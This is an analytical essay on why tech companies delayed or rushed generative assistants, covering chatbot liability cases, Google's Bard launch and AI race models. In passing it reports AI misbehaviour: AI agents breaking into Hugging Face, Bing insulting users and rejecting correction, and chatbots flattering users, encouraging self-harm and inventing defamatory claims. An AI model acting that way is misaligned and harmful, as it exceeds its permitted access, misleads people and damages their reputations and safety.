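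Even a warning that every user obeys does not protect people who never chose to use the product. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* reported that Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT within days of its release, after users had posted many misleading ones. Programmers who came to the site for help had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Neither had Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's AI agents broke into in 2026. Altman described those incidents as learning experiences.

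Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, quotes Altman as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of the benefits and people's freedom to use the technology. He made an exception for the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. He may well be right that the benefits outweigh the harm overall, since people accept deaths on the roads for the sake of cars. But the argument from consent no longer applies, because the people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2022, noting that automatic copywriting could help writers while harming everyone who has to sort through the results.

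### Whether companies use what they learn

Iterative deployment also depends on the company acting on the reports it gets, and Microsoft's record on this is not reassuring. In November 2022, more than two months before the Bing launch, a user of an earlier test version complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot was insulting and would not accept correction. The right team may not have seen the complaint, but Microsoft went on to release a chatbot with the same problem to a much larger group.

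OpenAI has better evidence of improvement. It reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor to produce factual content, and said that answers ChatGPT users had flagged as wrong were a main source of data for this improvement. The figure comes from OpenAI's own tests. GPT-4 was also a more capable model, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the flagged answers.

Feedback can also make a chatbot more engaging without making it more accurate. Noam Shazeer, a founder of the chatbot startup Character.AI, told The Washington Post that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he applied users' feedback. People evidently enjoyed the chatbot more, but that might have been because it agreed with them. Users press a thumbs-down button when an answer displeases them, so they are much more likely to flag rude answers, like those Bing's users shared, than reassuring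 falsehoods.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company in 2025 of rewriting its history. He is not opposed to learning from release, as he was the first-named author of the 2022 account of GPT-3's misuse. *How we think about safety and alignment* had attributed OpenAI's reluctance to release GPT-2 in 2019 to the company's old belief in sudden jumps. Brundage replied that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages over several months and shared what it learned at each one, which was already iterative deployment. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI* (2025), he thought the new version of events tilted the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

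Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", and there is some truth in that, but a precaution can be reasonable on the evidence available at the time even if nothing bad happens later. OpenAI has said it would change its plans if the balance of risks shifted, and might then limit a model to trusted users. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 in 2026, but only after the US government had raised concerns about cybersecurity.

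The case for an early but limited release is stronger for voice assistants than for a chatbot that anyone can use for anything. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, thought in early 2023 that OpenAI's models weren't necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, but that two years of user feedback had given OpenAI an advantage. Amazon lacked this kind of data and had to make up its examples of natural conversation. The free preview it promised in September 2023 could have supplied real examples, even if limited to volunteers and to conversation.

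## Whether liability for false answers carries weight

Even a small volunteer trial can produce an answer that harms somebody, who may then sue. Apple, Amazon and Google have enough users and money to attract lawsuits, so their lawyers could well have urged delay. But none of the three appears to have said publicly that it held back an assistant because of liability. Their executives and employees talked about reliability, reputation and engineering.

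This silence is weak evidence, because a company that admitted fearing lawsuits would give future plaintiffs something to quote. It is more useful to look at what false answers have cost companies in court and whether those companies changed their plans as a result.

### The grounds for a claim

Several branches of law apply to a false answer, and they protect different people. Defamation law protects the person the answer is about, who may never have used the chatbot. In the United States, a private person usually has to show that the publisher was at least negligent. A public figure has to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

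The law on negligent misstatement protects a person who relied on a false answer. The best-known chatbot case of this kind began on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to Hong and Foster, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, the chatbot answered that passengers could apply up to 90 days after the flight. Air Canada did not accept applications after travel.

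Air Canada in effect suggested that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity", as Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* reported. Rivers (2024), ruling for a small claims tribunal in British Columbia in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, rejected this defence and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. He needed no special law for AI, since a company is responsible for careless statements on its own website whatever software produces them.

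A German appeal court reached a similar result in May 2026 over false claims by a chatbot on a medical practice's website. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the two cases as signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text a company publishes. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the German decision is not final because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

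Product liability applies when a defective product injures someone, often even if the manufacturer was careful. Courts have traditionally not extended it to bad information. In 1991 a US appeals court ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court considered the book a product, but not the ideas in it. People who sue chatbot companies for product liability therefore tend to challenge the software's design, such as its tendency to agree with users, rather than a particular false sentence.

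Under consumer protection law, a state can sue a company that misleads its customers. The state generally doesn't have to trace a particular customer's loss to a particular answer, and it can seek a penalty for each violation.

### Whether the company is the author

American internet companies have a strong defence against many such claims. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue the user but not the forum. The immunity does not cover content that the company helped to create.

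Courts have not settled whether a language model's text counts as someone else's information. A company could argue that its model only recombines what other people wrote, much as a search engine displays extracts from their pages. This argument is most convincing when the model accurately summarises a false page, and least convincing for a hallucination, since no other person provided the false statement. In *Can AI Libel You*, the law professors Volokh and Bambauer argue that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content at all. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes a ruling, *Bouck*, that let a case proceed on the theory that a platform's generative advertising tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. That ruling came at an early stage of the case and does not bind other courts.

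Google doesn't seem to count on Section 230 immunity. When it asked a Delaware court in 2025 to dismiss a defamation suit over its AI, none of its three arguments relied on Section 230. A company confident of immunity would probably have raised it first, though Google may have had tactical reasons not to.

German courts have gone further. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices, but its first source was a law firm's warning about other companies. The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints at that address and pointed them to an online form. Eight days later, a search still returned similar text.

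In May the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled that the overview was Google's own statement, because it drew connections found in none of the linked pages. Google argued that users knew they should check AI answers against the links. The court replied that being able to check a false statement doesn't excuse the company that made it, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check its answers. The court issued an interim injunction that carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It did not award damages, and Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

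Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees a convergence with rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. That may slightly overstate the agreement, because four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court sided with Google in a trademark case about AI Overviews that mentioned cheap imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) attributes the difference to content, since the Berlin overviews largely repeated the search results while the Munich one added new claims. If that is right, German companies are most exposed to liability when their models hallucinate.

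### What the defamation suits have cost

OpenAI won the first American case to reach a decision. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. According to *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026), ChatGPT invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had been involved in embezzlement. Walters sued in Georgia, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

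She gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the text for fact. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it sometimes gave inaccurate information. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he had not shown any loss, since Riehl soon realised that the allegation was false and never published it. The law professor Eric Goldman observed in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) that the court seemed to treat efforts against hallucination as ruling out actual malice altogether.

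Under the ruling's reasoning, a company can protect itself by adding warnings and working to reduce false answers, without delaying a release. Warnings are less practical for a voice assistant, which speaks one answer aloud with no small print beside it. A company that advertises an assistant as dependable would also find it harder to argue that nobody should have believed its answers. The ruling is therefore more reassuring to the maker of an experimental chatbot than to Amazon or Apple.

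Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger claim than Walters had. In late 2024 customers began cancelling contracts. According to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong* (2025), they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. No such lawsuit existed. Wolf River's executives tried Google's correction tools, which didn't work, and sued in March 2025. One customer had cancelled a $150,000 contract that month even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as unusually strong because the company seems not to be a public figure and can point to lost business. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million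 to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court.

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta, alleging that its chatbot falsely placed him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise it on political bias, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. He then sued Google for $15 million over 22 statements by its AI, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record.

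In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). In Delaware, a claim has to be only possible, not probable, to survive at this stage, and the judge applied that standard generously. Starbuck's evidence of how far the statements had spread was a figure of 2,843,917 users given by Google's AI. Google objected that he could hardly accuse the software of habitually making false statements and then rely on its figure. Adams accepted the figure for now and left the effect of Google's disclaimers for later.

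The part of the ruling about notice is more important. Starbuck had complained publicly about Google's chatbot in 2023 and sent the company two letters in July and August 2025, before the statements he is suing over. If he can prove that the responsible people at Google knew of the errors and did nothing, he may be able to show actual malice. The Munich court also pointed out that Google had failed to check the overview even after complaints. A company that fears this kind of liability should answer complaints quickly, which it can only do after a release.

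| Case | Sum | Latest stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | C$812 awarded | Decided February 2024 |
| Walters v. OpenAI | None | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Undisclosed | Settled August 2025 |
| Wolf River v. Google | $110 million to $210 million estimated | Returned to state court, January 2026 |
| Munich publisher v. Google | Fine of up to €250,000 per future breach | Injunction, May 2026; Google said it would appeal |
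| Starbuck v. Google | $15 million sought | Judge refused to dismiss, July 2026 |

These sums are small for the defendants. Alphabet's revenue in 2024 was $350 billion, or about $40 million an hour, so Wolf River's highest estimate equals a little over five hours of revenue and Starbuck's claim equals 23 minutes. The cases are also few. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counted at least six American defamation suits over AI in two years. More have followed, including one by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who lost a concert after an AI Overview falsely identified him as a sex offender, according to OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026).

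Claims like Moffatt's would not add up to much either. Suppose that Alexa makes 1.8 million errors a day, as assumed earlier, that one in 10,000 costs somebody $500, and that all of these people sue and win. Amazon would pay $90,000 a day, or about $33 million a year, which is roughly half an hour of its sales.

### Suits over harm to users

The stakes are much larger in the suits over injuries to ChatGPT's users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. By October 2026 the company faced dozens of private suits, as well as suits by Florida and British Columbia, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

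On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages users to harm themselves or others. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product, and some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI. The states have not yet proved their allegations, and OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections for teenagers.

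The suits are only partly about hallucination. Bad medical advice is a false answer, but the main complaint is that ChatGPT is too agreeable, and a chatbot can do harm by agreeing with someone without stating anything false. The suits still show how liability can become large. Arizona's law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so 100,000 violations could in theory cost $1 billion. Courts rarely go that far, but a settlement can still be large enough to worry any board. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state that its social networks harmed children (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That is about 11% of Meta's revenue in 2024.

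That settlement came too late to affect decisions made in 2022. Even now, companies seem to respond to the prospect of such suits more by changing products after release than by delaying release. OpenAI, for example, announced parental controls within days of the Raine suit and kept ChatGPT available.

### Suits over Apple's advertising

The lawsuits against Apple over Siri instead concerned what the company had said about features it hadn't released. In March 2025, less than two weeks after Apple postponed the features, iPhone buyers filed a proposed class action in federal court in California. They argued that they had bought phones, or paid too much for them, because Apple advertised features it couldn't deliver. Shareholders sued that June, alleging that Apple had misled them about how long the work would take.

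Neither suit was over a false answer by Siri. The buyers would have had the same complaint even if the finished software had been perfect. A promise is also easier to sue over than a hallucination, because every buyer saw much the same advertisement, whereas each user of a chatbot gets different answers. If ten million buyers had each overpaid by $50 (an invented figure), Apple would owe $500 million.

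This kind of liability gives a company a reason to delay advertising its features but not to delay releasing them. Once the commercials had run, each month of delay strengthened the buyers' case, so if anything the suits gave Apple a reason to release the features sooner.

### Companies that cannot pay

The sums in most of these cases are too small to explain years of delay at any company. But liability could help explain why large companies moved more slowly than startups, if startups had less reason to care about it. The economist Steven Shavell set out the argument in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is *judgment-proof* to the extent that it lacks the assets to pay the damages it owes.

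In Shavell's model, a company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident causing harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. If the company is liable for all harm and can pay, its costs are the same as society's. If its assets *y* are less than *h*, it can lose only *y*, so it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* and takes too little care.

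Suppose that releasing an unreliable assistant carries a 10% chance of a $1 billion disaster, for an expected harm of $100 million. A company worth a trillion dollars would have to pay for all of the damage, so the full $100 million counts in its decision. A startup with $10 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected payment is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. If each company expects to gain $2 million from the release, the startup will release the assistant and the large company will not.

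The same reasoning applies to precautions. If spending $2 million on testing would halve the chance of the disaster, the large company would save $50 million in expected damages and the startup only $500,000, so the startup would skip the tests. It would need $40 million in assets before the tests were worth paying for. Shavell found that the problem is milder when a company is liable only for negligence, because proper care then removes all of its liability, not just part. The threshold here would fall to $20 million.

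The argument is sound, but it fits OpenAI poorly. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and a share sale in October 2025 valued it at $500 billion. Although that valuation doesn't measure OpenAI's cash, the company could certainly have paid Walters, and the states are suing it partly because it is worth suing. Being judgment-proof better explains the behaviour of small companies that build products on other companies' models.

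The argument also depends on the harm arriving all at once. Ordinary hallucinations cause many small losses, and most people who suffer them never sue, either because the loss is too small or because they never learn that the answer was false. If victims recover only 1% of the $100 million, the trillion-dollar company and the startup each pay $1 million, which is well within the startup's assets. The difference in their wealth then has no effect, and both companies take too little care. In principle, courts could correct this by multiplying damages by 100, but no court has done so for a chatbot.

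### Whether the threat delayed anything

Google's behaviour gives little sign that it feared defamation suits. Wolf River's alleged losses began in the year Google introduced AI Overviews, and Google kept extending the feature after the complaints and the suit. It seems to have come closest to blaming liability at the hearing in Munich in April 2026, where it argued that liability for the overviews would make it impossible to use AI in search at all. The court noted that Google had given no evidence for this.

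A privacy regulator did delay one of Google's products. When Google opened Bard widely in May 2023, it left out the European Union. The following month, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said that Google had not yet given it enough information about how Bard would protect personal data, and Bard reached the EU only in July. The legal trouble over voice assistants had also been mostly about privacy. Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay a $25 million penalty over children's Alexa recordings, and Apple agreed in 2025 to pay $95 million to settle claims that Siri had recorded people without permission. Lawyers at either company would have had more reason to worry about the privacy of users' messages to a generative assistant than about its wrong answers.

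Liability was probably a minor reason for the delays, though it may have added to other worries, particularly at Google. In 2022 no court had ruled on a language model's false statements, and a cautious lawyer might have imagined far worse outcomes than those that followed. That uncertainty may have encouraged caution even though actual awards could not have, but OpenAI and Microsoft faced the same uncertainty and released their chatbots anyway.

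### The EU's new product rules

Liability may matter more in Europe under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer is also liable for defects it introduces through later updates. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, provided the injured person shows that this is likely.

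The directive can hardly explain the earlier delays. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, but the EU adopted it only in October 2024, and a company worried about it would have wanted to release its assistant before the deadline rather than after. (That would not have helped for long, since a substantially modified version released later can count as a new product.)

It also covers only a limited range of harm. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. They can't claim under it for a damaged reputation or a purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Moffatt, Walters, Wolf River or Starbuck.

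The new rules apply most clearly to an assistant that controls devices. If Alexa switches on an oven by mistake and burns down a kitchen, the owner has a fairly straightforward claim. A claim over a wrong answer about a medicine is more doubtful, because the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's highest court ruled that inaccurate advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. National courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is more like the newspaper's advice or a machine's malfunction.

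## Whether caution survives competition

A rival's product can change a company's plans in days, while lawsuits take years. In early December 2022, Google lawyers were preparing slides for an executive meeting about product safety when their boss, Kent Walker, told them the agenda had changed, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). ChatGPT had been out for nine days, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wanted a set of AI products ready immediately.

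Google had resisted similar pressure from its own researchers for more than two years. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that the team behind Meena, the chatbot that became LaMDA, asked for a limited public release. Executives refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. The Google Assistant team also experimented with using LaMDA to answer users' questions, but Google didn't release that either. Two of LaMDA's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in frustration in 2021 and founded Character.AI. Google was therefore willing to lose good researchers over its caution, though not users.

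### Google's change of course

Pichai declared a "code red". Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features, Deccan Herald reported. Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019, returned to review the plans. Walker told the executives who reviewed sensitive technology that releasing AI was "the company priority", then asked, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, described the meeting to her staff in a recording quoted in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Some of the executives answered that they would keep their safety standards.

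Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and said in a presentation that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Sam Altman responded on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He promised that OpenAI would "continually decrease the level of risk we are comfortable taking" as its models became more powerful.

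The new standard varied by product. For the chatbot version of search, Google's priorities included getting facts right and keeping out misinformation. For other products, it set a lower bar and aimed to reduce false, hateful or dangerous output rather than prevent it. Gennai also distinguished between types of harm. She told her group that December that products would still have to score 100% on child safety, but that 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

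One employee who tested Bard before its release called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its scuba diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard got simple facts badly wrong.

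In March, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's release. People familiar with the process told reporters that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards, on 21 March.

Gennai disputed this account. She said that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to give a view on whether to proceed. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions, added risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided to launch Bard on a limited basis. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates.

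Critics and defenders of the launch agree on the main facts, that reviewers had serious concerns and Google released Bard anyway. However, people who object to a launch are more likely to talk to reporters than people who approve of it, and some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. If Gennai is right that senior leaders made the decision, then Google's leadership as a whole, rather than one manager overruling her staff, was willing to accept a risk that it had rejected for Meena.

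Improvements in the technology do not easily explain this. Google said it had made LaMDA safer and more accurate over the years, but it also said that it often reassessed its conditions for releasing products. Because there was so much excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard "even if it wasn't perfect", in Fox Business's paraphrase. Google still showed some caution by using a waitlist, disclaimers and a separate name.

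Other large companies came under similar pressure. Employees at Meta circulated memos urging the company to speed up its approval process for AI. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, replied that Meta was always looking for efficient reviews but that its priority was making the right decisions. Sam Schillace, an executive at Microsoft, wrote in March 2023 that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later, since the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term and "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks".

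Microsoft's haste can't all be a reaction to ChatGPT, though, because the company had already seen an opportunity in AI. Satya Nadella had been pushing every product team to adopt AI since the summer of 2022, after seeing OpenAI's newest model. Microsoft began breaking up one of its largest technology ethics teams that October, a month before ChatGPT came out, and laid off the remaining members in March 2023. It said hundreds of employees were still working on ethics.

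### A rule for when to launch

Timnit Gebru helped lead Google's ethical AI team before the company forced her out. In a Washington Post article, she said Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, but that it might now see "a threat to their core business, so maybe they should take a risk".

A simple rule makes this reasoning more precise. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Let *V* be the value of a company's existing business and *b* what it would gain from launching a new product. Let *q* be the chance that the product fails badly in public and *s* the share of *V* the company would lose if it did. Finally, let *d* be the share of *V* that the company would lose to rivals by waiting. It should launch when

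*b* + *dV* > *qsV*.

The left side is the loss from waiting, and the right side is the expected loss from a public failure. The table uses *V* = 100, *b* = 1 and *q* = 0.2.

| Situation | *d* | *s* | Cost of waiting | Expected cost of failure | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users will stay, product carries the main brand | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | Wait |
| Users may leave, product carries the main brand | 0.03 | 0.1 | 4 | 2 | Launch |
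| Users will stay, product has a separate name | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.4 | Launch |

An installed base can therefore encourage caution or haste, depending on whether users might leave. In the first two rows, the company switches from waiting to deploying once it expects to lose more than 1% of its business by waiting.

Dividing both sides by *V* gives *b*/*V* + *d* > *qs*. For a very large company, *b*/*V* is close to zero, so the decision depends on whether *d* is larger than *qs*. A startup with no existing business has *V* = 0, so it should launch whenever it expects any gain.

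The rule overstates the case for waiting because it assumes that waiting prevents the failure entirely. If a year's delay only cuts the chance of failure from 20% to 10%, waiting reduces the expected loss by 1 instead of 2. The company in the first row would then be indifferent between waiting and launching, and even a slight fear of losing users would be enough for it to launch.

The rule also ignores harm to users unless it becomes public and the company loses business as a result. When *d* rises from 0 to 0.03, the company releases the same product, with the same chance of giving somebody bad advice about landing a plane.

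Suppose two large companies face the same numbers, and each loses 3% of its business only if the other launches first. If both wait, neither has a reason to launch, since it would gain 1 and lose 2. But if one launches, the other loses 3 by waiting and only 1 by following, so it follows. Both waiting and both launching are therefore stable outcomes. If the company that launches first also wins the 3 that its rival loses, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Launching alone then yields a net gain of 2, so each company launches whatever the other does, and both end up with −1 when they could have had 0.

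Before November 2022, the large companies looked more like the first case than the second. Google could have launched first but held back LaMDA for a year and a half. If it had believed it could win many of its rivals' customers, it would have had a strong reason to launch. The situation was stable only while every company with a good chatbot had a business to protect, and OpenAI had almost none.

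### Whether users were likely to leave

The rule fits Google's behaviour fairly well. ChatGPT competed directly with search, and Google could also have lost a large part of that business through a single decision by Samsung, which was reportedly considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing as the search engine on its devices. So *d* was high, or at least Google's managers had reason to think so. Google kept *s* low by calling its new products "experiments". According to employees quoted in Insurance Journal, its leaders thought this label would make the public forgive the products' faults. Google waited 14 months after releasing Bard before it put generated answers into ordinary search results.

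Google's old voice assistant stayed on phones until September 2026, although Google faced the same rivals throughout. One reason may be that Google had made the switch to Gemini optional in February 2024. The people most likely to leave for a better assistant could choose Gemini, while those who depended on their timers could keep the old one. An optional upgrade lowers *d* without raising *s* much. The rule does not cover this case because it allows only for launching or waiting.

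This agreement between rule and behaviour is weak evidence by itself, because nobody measured *d* or *s* in 2022 and one can usually find values that fit whatever a company did. A better test is whether users of Apple and Amazon, which waited for years under the same rivalry, were less likely to leave.

Apple had one clear advantage over Google, because someone who preferred ChatGPT to Siri could install ChatGPT on an iPhone from May 2023, and Apple would still have sold the phone. According to Apple's annual reports, its iPhone revenue was $205 billion in the financial year that ended just before ChatGPT's release, $201 billion in each of the next two years, and $210 billion in the year to September 2025. The number of active Apple devices rose from over 2 billion at the end of 2022 to 2.35 billion two years later. People also kept using the old Siri, whose daily requests grew by about two-thirds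 between 2024 and September 2026.

These figures rule out an exodus, but we can't tell from them whether *d* was above or below the 1% at which the company in the example changes its mind. iPhone revenue fell by 2% in one year and rose by 4% in another for many reasons, so a 1% loss would not be noticeable. There is some evidence that AI mattered to buyers. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told investors in January 2025 that the iPhone 16 had done better, relative to the previous year's model, in countries where Apple's AI features were available. But the countries without them included China, where Apple had strong local competitors, and the new Siri was not available anywhere.

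The evidence on Alexa is thinner. People were still buying the devices, but Amazon's running total of sales can't fall even if people stop using their speakers, and its figure for hourly use covers only one point in the delay, so it can't show a trend. Amazon may also have had less to lose than Apple if users left, since the Alexa division was losing money. It would mainly have lost possible future profits and any shopping that people did through the speaker.

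Apple's users were probably less likely than Google's to switch to a competitor, and the same may be true of Amazon's. The rule predicts this, but it applies only to a company that has something to launch, and for most of the delay neither Apple nor Amazon did. The useful evidence comes from the 18 months after March 2025, when Apple had software that worked on most requests but did not release it, despite intense competition. This suggests that its managers did not expect to lose many customers by waiting.

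Apple's behaviour in 2024 fits the rule in a different way. Worried about its rivals, it promised a new Siri and let the existing one pass questions to ChatGPT. Both moves allowed Apple to compete without putting its name on unreliable answers, though the promise later hurt the company.

By June 2026, Craig Federighi was presenting the delay as a virtue. MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Swipes at AI Rivals Who Are 'Racing Forward'* (2026) quotes him saying that some companies were pursuing "AI for the sake of AI", and notes the irony, given Apple's two-year struggle with Siri. He said this at the event where Apple unveiled the finished replacement, so the remark is poor evidence of Apple's earlier motives.

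It is as hard to tell whether Google was right to fear losing its users as whether it was right to fear for its reputation earlier. Its search revenue kept growing after ChatGPT appeared, which could mean either that the threat was exaggerated and Google could have waited, or that Google kept its users because it moved quickly.

### Models of a race

In the launch rule, *d* is fixed, but in practice it depends on what rivals decide. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model that includes those decisions. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

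A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leading team is ahead by *L* and chooses a safety level of *σ*. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than *L* below *σ*, so it can expect at most *σ* − *L* from overtaking. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − *e*)*σ*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore choose any safety level up to *L*/*e* without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity,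 the leader can be completely safe.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and greater enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. Information about capabilities also increases it, because teams that know they are in a close race cut their safety levels to stay in it, while teams that know nothing about anyone's capability have less reason to.

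The model was not designed for chatbots, and two of its assumptions fit them badly. It assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, but Google released Bard four months after ChatGPT and remained one of the strongest companies in AI. It also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team, but when Bard made a mistake about a telescope, Google's shares fell and Microsoft's rose. A company that bears the losses from its own failures should be more careful than the teams in the model, but only about failures that people notice.

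The teams in the model also have no existing customers. A team with a profitable business could lose it by winning carelessly, which would make it more cautious, or by finishing second, which would make it less cautious. The net effect on caution is therefore ambiguous, as it is in the launch rule.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield took a less mathematical approach in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI. They argued that the usual incentives for companies to make safe products, such as customers, liability and regulation, may be too weak for AI. Companies might all prefer careful development and still cut corners because "each agent believes it is in their interest to defect rather than cooperate", as they wrote in a passage that Lawfare quotes.

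They identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely: companies trust each other, they gain from cooperating, they lose a good deal if nobody cooperates, a careful company loses little if others are careless, and a careless company gains little if others are careful. The example with two companies illustrates the last two conditions. The company that waited while its rival launched lost 3, and the problem became a prisoner's dilemma only when the rival could gain those 3. Loyal users reduce both the loss and the gain. An installed base that is hard to win over therefore makes cooperation easier, though it also protects companies with mediocre products.

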